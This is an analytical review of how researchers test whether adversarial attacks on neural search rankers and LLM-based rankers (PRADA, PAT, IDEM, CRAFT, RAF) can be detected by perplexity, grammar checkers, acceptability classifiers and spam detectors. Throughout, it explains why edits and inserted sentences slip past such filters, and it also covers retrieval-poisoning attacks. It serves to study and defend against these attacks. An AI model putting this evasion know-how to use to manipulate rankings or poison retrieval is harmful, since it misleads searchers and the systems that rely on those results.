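GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, and the average MS MARCO document is longer than that. Li and colleagues therefore scored documents piece by piece with a sliding window. Cutting the text at the limit is simpler but leaves any later edits unscored.

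Truncating a document before scoring it can also make edits easier to detect. PRADA probably makes its 15 or so changes in the first 385 words of a document. These changes raise perplexity by about 12% when measured over those words alone, but by 4% over the full 1,129 words.

The same choice affects attacks that insert text. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced RAF, an attack on language models that rank products. It adds 30 generated tokens to a product description. Xing and colleagues compute perplexity over the description and the added text together to measure the fluency of the final text.

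The description then dilutes any problems in the insertion. Suppose 30 inserted tokens have a perplexity of 200, which is very poor, and the description has 70 tokens with a perplexity of 15. The combined perplexity is exp(0.3 ln 200 + 0.7 ln 15), or about 33. With a description of 300 tokens, it would be about 19, and the insertion would be hard to detect from the score.

Xing and colleagues' choice to compute perplexity over the whole product description is reasonable, since a filter that scores whole descriptions would get the same number. But a shopper reads the inserted words, and a filter could score each sentence separately. Also reporting the insertion's perplexity, computed with the description as context, would cover these cases.

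For book descriptions and the Llama-3.1-8B ranker, RAF's combined score was 15.90, compared with 76.02 and 92.41 for two earlier attacks. The comparison is fair in that all three attacks added 30 tokens to the same kind of description. But Xing and colleagues report no perplexity for the unedited descriptions, so the table does not show how much RAF raised perplexity.

Xing and colleagues measured perplexity with parts of RAF switched off. It was 13.14 with only the readability goal, 14.10 when the goal of raising the product's rank was added, and 75.07 without the readability goal. RAF measures readability by the surprisal of each new token, the same quantity that perplexity averages. The attack therefore minimises the score later used to judge it, as PAT does with its penalty on improbable word sequences.

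Scoring shorter stretches of text would counter the dilution. Two substitutions that add 3 nats each to a 20-token sentence raise its perplexity by 35%, compared with the 4% for a whole document. But Wang and colleagues' results show that the scores of such short texts vary enormously even when the writing is good, and a filter that checks every sentence on a long page has dozens of chances to flag an unperturbed one.

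## Grammar checkers and linguistic acceptability classifiers

A grammar checker counts errors instead of averaging over words, so a long page doesn't dilute the effect of an error as it does with perplexity. A misspelled word adds one to the count whether the page has 50 words or 1,000. Like perplexity, the count can be computed from the page alone.

Several papers on ranking attacks use Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant. Chen and colleagues report three of its outputs: correctness issues (spelling, grammar and punctuation), suggestions about problems such as wordy or unclear sentences, and a quality score. Grammarly keeps the models behind these outputs private, and Chen and colleagues do not say how it computes the quality score. LanguageTool, a rival checker, has an open-source core, so a researcher can look up the rule that flagged a phrase.

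### Grammarly in the IDEM experiment

Chen and colleagues collected 100 passages for 50 queries and ran Grammarly on the originals and on each attack's version of the same passages.

| Passages | Correctness issues per passage | Suggestions per passage | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1.80 | 4.23 | 59 |
| IDEM, choosing among up to 100 sentences | 2.29 | 5.06 | 57 |
| IDEM, choosing among up to 500 sentences | 2.31 | 5.18 | 57 |
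| PAT | 2.40 | 6.21 | 52 |
| Query placed at the start | 2.39 | 6.50 | 49 |
| Brittle-BERT | 3.74 | 7.12 | 41 |
| PRADA | 5.51 | 11.0 | 22 |

The quality score never goes up as the number of suggestions rises, so it adds little to the counts.

IDEM inserts a generated sentence of up to 12 words into a passage. On average, Grammarly found about 0.5 more correctness issues and 0.8 more suggestions in each IDEM passage than in its original. At the rate found in the originals, 12 more words of ordinary MS MARCO text would add about 0.4 issues and 0.9 suggestions. By Grammarly's count, the generated sentence is therefore about as flawed as the web text around it.

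PRADA has the worst scores, well behind Brittle-BERT, even though Brittle-BERT opens its passages with gibberish. One reason may be that a grammar checker counts errors regardless of how bad each one is. A string like "pendingerabidheartedivating" can count as a single misspelling, while PRADA's substitutions are scattered through the passage and each can cause a separate error. A reader would probably find the gibberish more disturbing than any one of PRADA's errors.

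### Errors in ordinary web text

The originals average about 1.8 correctness issues in 58 words. Web pages contain typing errors, missing capitals, menu items and sentences cut off in the middle, and a checker built for finished prose flags many of these. The attack therefore added about 3.7 of the 5.51 issues in PRADA's passages, and attributing all 5.51 to it would overstate the damage by about half.

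The same errors make filtering harder. Chen and colleagues report only averages, so estimating the effect of a threshold requires a rough model. Suppose the number of correctness issues per passage follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A filter that flags passages with four or more issues would then catch 80% of PRADA's passages and 20% of IDEM's, and would wrongly flag 11% of the originals. Real counts probably vary more, because some pages are carefully edited and others are full of errors, which would raise the false-positive rate.

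None of the papers that use Grammarly to evaluate ranking attacks reports such a rate. They compare average error counts, which can show that an attack adds errors but not whether a filter could identify the edited pages.

### Comparing counts across papers

In their 2023 experiment with topic attacks, Liu and colleagues ran the online checkers Grammarly and Chegg Writing on MS MARCO documents averaging 408 words. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) used Grammarly again in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* to test an attack that combines edits to words, phrases and sentences. They cut documents off at a length of 512 and allowed each attack to change 25 terms.

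| Test | Checker | PRADA's limit on changed words | Errors in originals | Errors after PRADA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, passages | Grammarly, correctness only | 20 | 1.80 | 5.51 | 3.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023, documents | Grammarly | 50 | 56 | 97 | 1.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023, documents | Chegg Writing | 50 | 30 | 53 | 1.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024, documents | Grammarly | 25 | 59 | 108 | 1.8 |

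The first row can't be compared directly with the others because its texts are much shorter and its count covers only correctness. The two document papers each give a single total, which probably includes style suggestions. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, a 408-word document would have about 13 correctness issues, or 42 issues with suggestions included, which is much closer to 56.

Error counts also depend on the checker. On the same original documents, Grammarly found 56 errors and Chegg Writing found 30. The order of the attacks is more stable, because both checkers rank the nine sets of documents in the 2023 test in the same order except for one neighbouring pair.

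The two papers by Liu and colleagues should be the easiest to compare, because they use the same checker and collection and their original documents have similar error counts (56 and 59), but their results conflict. PRADA added 41 errors in 2023, when it could replace 50 words, and 49 in 2024, when it could replace only half as many. Overwriting a run of words with query terms added 55 errors in 2023, more than any other edit, but only 8 in 2024. Its 2024 total of 67 errors matched IDEM's, although annotators in that year's test marked almost all of the documents stuffed with query terms as attacked.

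In the 2023 test, putting five random query terms at the start of a document raised Grammarly's error count from 56 to 85. The increase is hard to believe as a count of errors per document, because five words can hardly contain 29 errors, and the paper does not explain it.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. In the 2023 test, Liu and colleagues' own word-replacement attack, which replaces 50 words, added 51 errors without its penalty for unnatural text and 17 with it. For this attack, the penalty was based on the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score, which has no component for grammar. The score barely changes when a single word in a long document is wrong, but an attack that maximises it at every step evidently makes fewer ungrammatical replacements.

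Any of these tests would be difficult to repeat because Grammarly can change its models at any time, and the papers identify it only by its web address or the year. If the same passages produced different counts today, nobody could tell whether the service had changed or the original researchers had used different settings. The results are still meaningful if the researchers checked the original and perturbed texts at about the same time, with the same settings. Saving the checker's full output would also help, because later readers could see which words it had flagged.

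### Wrong words that pass

A grammar checker cannot detect a change in the author's meaning if the result is still correct English. Among PRADA's edits to the passage about the baby sling, any spelling checker should flag "ord" but would accept "wear" in place of "carry". A checker would also accept "five days" in the rice passage and BERT-Attack's "explicit relation discovery", since both are correct English.

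The edits most likely to mislead a reader are often of this kind. An attacker can also run a checker before publishing and discard every substitution it flags. This would probably make the attack only slightly less successful, since the grammar checker in Morris and colleagues' experiment barely affected the success rate.

Grammar checkers are even less likely to catch attacks that insert whole sentences. In one example from Bigdeli and colleagues, IDEM ends a page about tax forms with "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return." The sentence makes no sense, but it is well formed, so a checker looking for spelling and grammar errors should not flag it.

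### Acceptability classifiers

An acceptability classifier can judge a text as a whole instead of counting its errors. Linguists call a sentence acceptable if it sounds well formed to a native speaker. Most acceptability classifiers learn from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman published in 2019. It contains about 10,000 English example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable according to the publication it came from.

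An invented but typical pair is "Mary persuaded John to leave" and "Mary persuaded to leave John". The examples are standalone sentences, mostly short and made of common words. A language model trained on them takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the probability that the text is acceptable.

MS MARCO passages differ from the classifier's training data. They have three or four sentences on average and often include a heading, a list or a sentence fragment. The training data contain no labeled passages in which three sentences are fine and the fourth is garbled, so the classifier scores such a passage without having learned how much one bad sentence should count.

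Scoring each sentence separately would be closer to the training data, but then the researcher has to combine the scores. Averaging hides a single bad sentence, as it does with similarity scores. Rejecting a text if any sentence fails is too harsh on long pages. If the classifier accepts 95% of ordinary sentences and its mistakes are independent, a four-sentence passage would pass 81% of the time and a 60-sentence document less than 5% of the time.

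Acceptability is also a narrow property, because a sentence can be grammatical and still be absurd, as linguists have long shown with examples. In Bigdeli and colleagues' tax example, the original page scored 0.87 for acceptability, and the version with IDEM's circular sentence at the end scored 0.89.

### Quality scores in CRAFT and its dataset

CRAFT, an attack by Bigdeli and colleagues, trains a large language model to write a sentence that raises a passage's rank when inserted into it. For training examples, they had another model, Qwen3-32B, write such sentences and kept the ones that worked. *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*, by Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues, describes this collection and gives average scores before and after the insertion. The larger of the collection's two versions, Gold, has 10,000 passages.

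| Passages in the Gold set | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Acceptability before | Acceptability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally ranked 51–100 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Originally at the bottom | 51.4 | 67.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Perplexity rose by 14% in the first group and by 31% in the second, while acceptability barely changed. The smaller version, which keeps only the most effective insertions, shows the same pattern. Khosrojerdi and colleagues write that perplexity stays "within acceptable ranges" and that even the most aggressive insertions pass acceptability checks. But they set no range for perplexity and no pass mark for acceptability, so the scores support the weaker claim that the passages' average acceptability fell by about 0.01 at most.

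A stable average can also hide changes in both directions. A clean sentence may raise the score of a badly written passage, and an awkward one may lower the score of a good passage. The unedited bottom-ranked passages average 0.72, which suggests that many of them are badly written. If the classifier's scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, as is common, it would reject more than a quarter of these originals.

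The two measures probably diverge because they detect different problems. A sentence that links the query to a bottom-ranked passage, as in IDEM, adds words that don't fit the passage, which raises perplexity. Each sentence is still well formed, so the score from a classifier trained on isolated sentences changes little. Neither score directly tests whether the new sentence belongs in the passage.

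The measures disagree in one part of the Gold set. Among passages from the bottom of the list, those with the new sentence after the third sentence have both the lowest perplexity of any position (64.6) and the lowest acceptability (0.63). There are only 142 of these passages, and each must have at least three sentences, so their length may explain part of the difference. Khosrojerdi and colleagues do not give the passages' scores before the edit, which would show whether the difference was already there.

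By definition, a sentence inserted into a document in the dataset must preserve the document's fluency and consistency, as judged by a coherence function whose value must exceed a threshold. In practice, according to Bigdeli and colleagues, who use the same procedure, the sentence must contain at least five key terms associated with the query, or close equivalents. This tests the sentence's relevance but not whether it reads well or fits the passage.

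One advantage of this evidence is that Bigdeli and colleagues did not optimise for low perplexity, as PAT and RAF do, or use the acceptability score as a training signal. Their last training stage rewarded only sentences that moved a passage into the top ten, so the fluency comes mostly from the language model itself.

The CRAFT paper compares the attack with earlier ones. LanguageTool checked only 100 passages per method because its online service limits usage. The other two scores cover all the target passages for the 200 test queries.

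| Passages | LanguageTool errors | Quality | Acceptability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 45.1 |
| CRAFT, Llama version | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 42.5 |
| CRAFT, Qwen version | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 44.8 |
| IDEM | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| AttChain | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 46.5 |
| PAT | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 54.7 |
| Brittle-BERT | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 135.3 |
| PRADA | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 118.4 |

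(AttChain uses a language model to rewrite parts of a document in several steps.)

The paper labels its grammar columns correctness, suggestions and quality, as Chen and colleagues did, but its numbers come from LanguageTool instead of Grammarly. The suggestions column, which the table above omits, is never more than 0.2 below the correctness column. LanguageTool proposes replacements for most of the errors it flags, so the suggestions column probably counts the same errors as the correctness column, minus those without a proposed replacement. Grammarly's results contain about twice as many suggestions as correctness issues.

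CRAFT's quality score of 0.8 is higher than the originals' 0.7, although the number of errors is the same. Bigdeli and colleagues don't give a formula for the score, but errors per word would account for the difference. CRAFT adds about 20 words to a passage of about 58, so the same 2.2 errors come to one in every 35 words instead of one in every 26. Sorting all the methods by this rate reproduces the order of their quality scores. This includes EMPRA, another attack that inserts sentences, which has nearly twice as many errors as the originals and the same quality score. The score therefore seems to be diluted by added text in the same way as perplexity, and an attacker could raise it by adding clean text.

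The twenty words CRAFT inserts add almost no LanguageTool errors, whereas twenty words of ordinary MS MARCO text would add about 0.8. A filter that flags text with too many errors can't use this difference to detect the insertions, and one that flags text with too few would also flag every carefully edited page.

The acceptability column shows that the classifier reacts to bad edits. It scores Brittle-BERT far below PRADA, although LanguageTool errors rank them the other way, probably because a passage that opens with gibberish looks unlike any acceptable sentence. When used as a pass-or-fail detector, the classifier passes only 4% of Brittle-BERT's passages.

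Bigdeli and colleagues write that the Llama version of CRAFT "fully matches" the originals' acceptability. The scores have only one decimal place, so two values of 0.8 could differ by almost 0.1. That is roughly the gap between the Llama and Qwen versions, and it may be the whole difference between CRAFT and IDEM.

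## Detectors built for term spam

Spam detectors look for signs, often word counts, that someone worded a page to match searches, whereas grammar checkers and acceptability classifiers judge how well a text is written. Search engines needed spam detectors long before neural rankers, because older ranking formulas raised a page's score for each extra occurrence of a query word. Researchers studying ranking attacks run a detector from that period on their perturbed documents and take a low detection rate as a sign that the attack could get past a spam filter.

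### Spotting spam from a page's content

In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) looked for measurable differences between spam pages and ordinary ones. They counted the words in each page and its title, calculated how probable the page's short word sequences were (a measure related to perplexity), and measured how much a standard compression program could shrink the page. Such programs store repeated text only once, so a page that repeats its phrases shrinks much more than ordinary prose.

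No single feature was reliable enough, so the study combined ten in a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. On 17,168 hand-labelled pages, the best classifier caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86%) and wrongly flagged about 1.3% of the non-spam pages.

This method should easily catch query-term repetition, since fifty words of "does do government" compress to almost nothing. Synonym substitution tends to make a page compress slightly less, because replacing one of several occurrences of a word with a different word reduces repetition.

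In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2011) trained a simple classifier on four-character sequences from spam and ordinary pages, then used it to score the roughly 500 million English pages in the ClueWeb09 web crawl. The results, known as the Waterloo spam scores, are percentiles, so a page with a score of 70 looks less like spam than 70% of the collection. Researchers often use them to remove spam before a ranking experiment.

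The published scores apply to the pages as crawled, so testing an attack would require running the classifier again on the perturbed versions. Liu and colleagues attacked ClueWeb09 documents in their 2023 paper on topic attacks, but used a different spam detector, the one Wu and colleagues had used for PRADA.

### How OSD scores a page

That detector is called utility-based term spamicity. *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (Zhou, Pei and Tang, 2008) defined the score, and *OSD* (Zhou and Pei, 2009) presented a program for Online Spam Detection that uses it. Later papers call the score OSD.

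The score compares a page with the most extreme spam page someone could make from the same keywords, meaning the words left after removing common ones such as "the" and "of". It uses TF-IDF, an older ranking formula that multiplies how often a word occurs on a page (term frequency) by how rare the word is in the collection (inverse document frequency, or IDF). Zhou and colleagues define IDF as the number of documents in the collection divided by the number that contain the word, so a word found in one of 200 documents has an IDF of 200.

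Suppose a page has l keyword occurrences and n distinct keywords, so that r = l − n of the occurrences are repeats. A spammer who has to use every keyword at least once gets the highest total TF-IDF by spending all the repeats on the rarest keyword. The score is the page's actual total divided by that maximum:

OSD = Σ cᵢdᵢ / [(r + 1)·d_max + Σ′ dᵢ]

Here cᵢ is the number of times keyword i occurs, dᵢ is its IDF, d_max is the IDF of the rarest keyword, and Σ′ sums the IDFs of all the other keywords. A score of 1 means the page is as extreme as it could be.

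An invented page has 12 keyword occurrences: "rice" four times (IDF 20), "store" three times (10), "days" three times (5), "fridge" once (100) and "bacteria" once (200). Its total is 80 + 30 + 15 + 100 + 200 = 425. The total would be highest if all seven repeats were of "bacteria", which has the highest IDF. That gives 8 × 200 for "bacteria" plus 135 for the other four keywords, or 1,735. The page's score is 425/1,735, or 0.24. The table shows the score after each of three edits.

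| Version of the page | Total | Maximum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 425 | 1,735 | 0.24 |
| "fridge" overwrites two of "store" and two of "days" | 795 | 1,735 | 0.46 |
| "rice" overwrites the same four words | 475 | 1,735 | 0.27 |
| "microbes" (IDF 1,000) replaces "bacteria" | 1,225 | 8,135 | 0.15 |

Repeating a rare word nearly doubles the score, while repeating a common one barely changes it. The synonym substitution lowers the score because "microbes" becomes the rarest word, which raises the maximum that the formula compares the whole page against.

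The formula can give a short text a high score however well written it is. If no keyword occurs twice, the page's total equals the maximum, and the score is 1. More generally, every page scores at least 1/(r + 1), so a page with 11 or fewer repeats always scores above 0.08.

The calculation also depends on how IDF is defined. Most search software uses the logarithm of the ratio, which narrows the gap between rare and common words. With logarithms, the original page would score 0.62 instead of 0.24.

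### Accuracy on the pages it was built for

Zhou and colleagues tested the score on 8,239 British web pages from a crawl made in May 2006. Volunteers had judged the pages, and 767 counted as spam. For utility-based term spamicity, a threshold of 0.65 gave the best balance between precision, the share of flagged pages that are spam, and recall, the share of spam pages that are flagged. The researchers presented the score as a matter of degree and left each user to choose a threshold according to how much spam they would tolerate.

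The score did worst of the three content-based methods in the paper. A decision tree trained on ten features from Ntoulas and colleagues did better, with 82.0% precision and 83.1% recall. A second score by Zhou and colleagues did best. It combines six signs of spam, including repeated keywords in the title, text in the same colour as the background, and keywords in the web address.

They attribute the weaker result to the formula's assumption that searchers are equally likely to use any of the page's keywords. But spammers know that people search for some words far more than others.

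Researchers studying ranking attacks chose the weakest of the three scores, the utility-based one, possibly because it needs only the text and a table of IDF values. The stronger score also needs the title, the web address, hidden text and the wording of links from other pages, none of which come with an MS MARCO passage.

### PRADA's detection rates

Wu and colleagues ran OSD on MS MARCO documents edited with query-term repetition and with PRADA. They flagged a document when its score exceeded the threshold.

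| Threshold | Repetition flagged | PRADA flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 81.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.075 | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.070 | 90.2% | 9.3% |
| 0.065 | 93.4% | 11.4% |
| 0.060 | 96.2% | 13.9% |
| 0.055 | 98.2% | 15.6% |
| 0.050 | 99.4% | 19.2% |

They conclude that PRADA evades spam detection much more easily than repetition does. The table supports this at every threshold, but it has no column for the original documents, so the PRADA figures are hard to interpret.

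The effect of PRADA on detection can't be determined from the published 19.2% in the last row without knowing how many of the originals OSD flags at the same threshold of 0.05. If it flags 2% of them, PRADA makes a document almost ten times as likely to be flagged, and a search engine could make some use of the signal. If it flags 19%, PRADA has no effect on detection. If it flags 25%, PRADA makes documents less likely to be flagged.

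The repetition column has the same gap. Wu and colleagues had the original of every perturbed document, so adding a column for the originals would have taken very little work.

A later benchmark, *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), provides the missing comparison for passages. At a threshold of 0.16, OSD flagged 28.1% of original passages and 25.8% of PRADA's versions of them, so PRADA's edits made passages slightly less likely to be flagged. These figures can't be used to infer the rates for documents, because passages have fewer repeats and their scores run on a different scale.

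### Which form of the score produced these rates

The PRADA paper gives no reason for its thresholds, which are 8 to 13 times lower than the 0.65 that worked best for Zhou and colleagues. A difference that large can change the result completely. In the benchmark, a threshold of 0.66 flagged none of the perturbed passages from any attack.

The published formula is a poor fit for the rates of 81.0% for repetition and 7.1% for PRADA, whether it uses plain IDF ratios or logarithms. With plain ratios, repeating a query word would seldom push a long page over 0.08, because query words are usually far more common than the rarest word on the page. With logarithms, almost any page would score above 0.08 before any edits.

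The rates make more sense if the software counted only query words in the numerator, instead of all the page's keywords. For the invented page and the query "rice fridge", this gives 0.10 for the original, 0.33 after the repetition of "fridge" and 0.02 after the change to "microbes".

The benchmark results also suggest that OSD's score depends on the query's words. When Chen and colleagues used OSD to filter candidate passages at a threshold of 0.16, it flagged about three in ten originals overall, but it discarded an average of 0.74 relevant passages per query, and most queries have only one. Relevant passages tend to contain the query's words, so a score based on those words would flag them more often. This is an inference, because the papers give only the detector's name and source.

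If the inference is correct, the missing column matters even more. A good page about storing rice will mention rice and fridges many times, so it could easily get a higher spam score than an irrelevant page that an attacker has edited with synonyms. Even a false-positive rate for the PRADA originals would understate how often the detector wrongly flags relevant pages, because most of those originals were irrelevant to their queries.

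### Liu and colleagues' topic attacks

Liu and colleagues used the same detector on attacks that raise a document's ranking for about 20 related queries at once. Their lowest threshold was 0.02, less than half of PRADA's lowest. They also report no rate for the original documents, but they had three annotators judge a sample of documents from each attack, so OSD can be compared with human readers.

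| Documents | Flagged at 0.08 | Flagged at 0.02 | Annotators' "attacked" marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of words overwritten with query terms | 67.6% | 97.1% | 96% |
| Five random query terms at the start | 24.7% | 80.2% | 95% |
| PRADA | 11.2% | 50.5% | 38% |
| Liu and colleagues' added phrase, no naturalness penalty | 9.7% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Liu and colleagues' word replacement, no naturalness penalty | 9.0% | 46.0% | 66% |
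| PAT | 8.0% | 46.2% | 27% |
| Liu and colleagues' added phrase, with penalty | 6.4% | 38.3% | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues' word replacement, with penalty | 4.5% | 25.6% | 25% |
| Originals | not reported | not reported | 11% |

OSD and the annotators agree that the two edits made of query terms are the most suspicious. Among the other edits, OSD hardly distinguishes ones that people found very different. At a threshold of 0.08, it flagged 9.7% of the documents with an unpenalised added phrase and 8.0% of PAT's, while the annotators marked 86% and 27% of them, respectively, as attacked. At the same threshold, OSD flagged PRADA's documents more often than those from either unpenalised attack, although people noticed PRADA's edits much less often.

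Judging from the 0.02 column, a filter set that low would probably flag a large share of unedited pages. PAT and the added-phrase attacks insert only five words into documents that average 408, yet between 38% and 55% of these documents scored above 0.02. Five words are unlikely to be responsible in most cases, so many of the documents had probably crossed the threshold already.

The two papers' results also differ where their thresholds overlap. At 0.06, OSD flagged 13.9% of PRADA documents in the original test and 18.4% in the later one, while the rate for documents overwritten with query terms fell from 96.2% to 78.3%. Liu and colleagues drew the inserted terms at random from a group of queries, so each term occurred less often than in the PRADA test, where the attacker had a single query to repeat.

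They conclude that their naturalness penalty helps documents avoid suspicion, and the rates do fall when the penalty is applied. For word replacement, the share flagged at 0.08 drops from 9.0% to 4.5%, while the share marked by annotators drops from 66% to 25%. Most of the improvement that readers noticed was therefore in something that OSD doesn't measure.

### Why word counts say little about synonyms

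OSD depends only on how often each word occurs and how rare it is. Shuffling a page's words into random order doesn't change the score. Grammatical errors and reversals of meaning don't change it either, unless they introduce words that are rarer or more frequent.

Repetition attacks repeat a few words many times, which is what OSD measures. A word-substitution attack spreads its changes over different words and usually introduces each new word only once. If PRADA changes about 15 words in a document and few of the replacements belong to the query, the query-word totals barely change. Replacing a repeated word with a synonym can even reduce the count of a query word, and an unusual synonym can lower the score by becoming the rarest word on the page.

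OSD may have flagged slightly fewer PRADA passages than originals in the benchmark because some of the replacement words are rare. In the baby-sling passage, "ord" and "bondage" are much rarer in web text than the words they replaced. Readers would see them as obvious mistakes, but in OSD's formula they raise the maximum, which makes the rest of the page look less stuffed with keywords.

A low OSD detection rate for PRADA therefore adds little to what is already known from how the attack works. It confirms that the attack does not rely on stuffing a page with query words, which an experimenter could also establish by counting those words before and after the edit. The result would be more informative for an attack such as IDEM, which tends to add query words, and OSD does catch IDEM's passages more often than PRADA's in the benchmark.

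### OSD as a stand-in for a search engine's filter

Researchers can't run a search engine's own spam filter because no company publishes one in full. OSD is a defensible substitute because it is public, needs no training data, and can handle thousands of documents. Word substitution also leaves a page's links unchanged, so a text-only detector tests the part of the page that the attack changed.

Chen and colleagues also defend the method by writing that Microsoft adCenter, the company's advertising service, has validated it, and they cite the paper that introduced PAT. The original papers give this claim little support. Tang worked at Microsoft AdLab and Microsoft helped fund the research, but the reported accuracy comes from the British pages of 2006, and neither paper describes a trial in a Microsoft product.

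The comparison is weaker still because Zhou and Pei built OSD as a browser plug-in that scores each page a person visits. They designed it for computers with no map of the web's links and no stored copies of its pages, and they contrast these with a search engine, which has both. They also had to query search engines to estimate how common each word was. Google and Bing, whose anti-spam systems have to protect an entire index, do not have these limits.

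The low detection rates for PRADA show that it gets past one filter, designed for an observer with much less information than a search engine has. A real search engine's filter might also miss the edits, since a system built mainly to find links for sale or copied text might not flag a few odd synonyms.

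## The same documents under several tests at once

Most of the tests so far used their own documents, so when two of them disagree, the documents may be the reason. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 benchmark, which is also the source of the earlier false-positive rate for the OSD spam detector on passages. For each MS MARCO query, they picked three passages at random from positions 51 to 1,000 of a cross-encoder's ranking and edited one with PRADA, one with PAT and one with IDEM. They kept an edited passage only if it rose in the ranking.

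The dataset has 143,897 perturbed passages for training and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original. Because there are as many originals as perturbed passages, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

### Opposite verdicts on the same attacks

Chen and colleagues ran three tests that need no examples of attacks: the OSD spamicity score, GPT-2 perplexity and an acceptability classifier. For each test, they chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on the training passages from all three attacks. These were 0.16 for spamicity, 44.0 for perplexity and 0.67 for acceptability.

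| Test | Accuracy on PRADA | Accuracy on PAT | Accuracy on IDEM | Accuracy on all | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 59.2% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 61.4% | 26.5% |
| Acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 73.1% | 26.2% |

Spamicity and perplexity have nearly the same overall accuracy but rank the three attacks in opposite orders. PRADA is the best hidden by spamicity and the worst hidden by perplexity. A paper that reported only one score could reach either conclusion about the same passages, depending on which score it used.

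The reversal follows from what each attack changes. PRADA's ill-fitting synonyms raise perplexity but hardly change the word counts that spamicity depends on. IDEM's sentence tends to repeat query words in probable wording, so it raises spamicity with little effect on perplexity. PAT's short phrase falls between the other two on both tests.

Spamicity barely distinguishes PRADA's perturbed passages from the originals. When Chen and colleagues tuned its threshold on PRADA passages alone, the best value was 0.36, which flagged fewer than 1% of the perturbed passages and fewer than 1% of the originals, for an accuracy of 50.0%.

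The acceptability classifier did best overall, even though it had not been trained on any attacks. It caught about 87% of the PRADA and PAT passages but only 44.5% of IDEM's. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRADA and PAT introduce grammatical errors.

Since the tests miss different attacks, a search engine might flag any passage that fails at least one of them. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but if the tests' errors on originals were independent, spamicity and perplexity together would wrongly flag about 47% of the originals, and all three tests about 61%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because a badly written page is likely to fail both the perplexity and acceptability tests.

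### When low perplexity is the warning sign

The benchmark treats high perplexity as suspicious, which suits PRADA but not some later attacks on systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model. *ADMIT* (2025) studies such an attack on automated fact-checking. It mixed 100 manipulated passages with 900 clean ones and measured how well perplexity separated them. The area under the curve was 0.23, while random guessing would give 0.5, so clean passages usually had higher perplexity than manipulated ones. A perplexity filter wrongly flagged over 60% of clean passages and caught fewer than 20% of manipulated ones.

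*ADMIT* describes these scores as computed with cl100k_base, a tokenizer. A tokenizer splits text into tokens but assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which language model produced the scores.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B. On one collection of questions, the 495 clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while the 275 manipulated documents averaged 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). On a collection of financial texts, the manipulated documents were also more fluent than the clean ones.

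A filter that flagged low perplexity instead of high would catch these documents, but it would also flag the most fluently written clean pages. It would do worse than guessing on PRADA, whose edits raise perplexity. A defender therefore has to know which attack to expect before deciding whether to flag high or low perplexity.

A perplexity filter may miss edited documents even when the attack reliably raises their perplexity. The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) raised the perplexity of every document it edited. But most of the edited documents still scored below the 100 most perplexing documents in a collection of about 50,000, and none scored above the collection's maximum. A filter strict enough to remove those 100 unedited documents would still miss most of the edited ones.

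*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also found perplexity ineffective when computed over a whole text. It proposes comparing the two halves of a text instead, on the theory that fluency varies more within manipulated texts. This should work against an attack that puts gibberish at the start of a page. IDEM's fluent sentence should be harder to catch, and so should PRADA's substitutions, which can fall in both halves.

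### Classifiers that have seen the attack

Chen and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on the benchmark's labelled pairs. Supervised classifiers like these learn from the labels whatever separates the perturbed passages from the originals. This table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa classifiers that saw the passage without the query.

| Trained on | Tested on PRADA | Tested on PAT | Tested on IDEM |
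|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| PAT | 55.6% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| IDEM | 49.7% | 54.6% | 96.9% |
| All three | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The classifier trained on PRADA caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of their originals, but it caught only 0.39% of PAT's passages and none of IDEM's. The acceptability classifier did better against unfamiliar attacks. With its threshold tuned on PRADA alone, it scored 73.0% on the whole test set, compared with 66.1% for the RoBERTa classifier trained on PRADA.

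These results undermine any claim of imperceptibility that doesn't specify the observer. Spamicity detection could not tell the PRADA passages from the originals, but a program trained on such passages identified nearly all of them, so they must share some regular pattern. If researchers claim that an attack "evades detection", readers need to know which detectors they ran and whether any had trained on that attack's output. A search engine could get such training data for any published method by running the attack itself.

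The high scores may also come from superficial traces, such as odd spacing left by the program that reassembles the text, which an attacker could remove without changing a single word. Chen and colleagues don't examine what the classifiers learned. However, a BERT classifier that saw the query and trained on IDEM reached 72.4% on PAT, which suggests it learned something more general, perhaps because both attacks insert text written to match the query.

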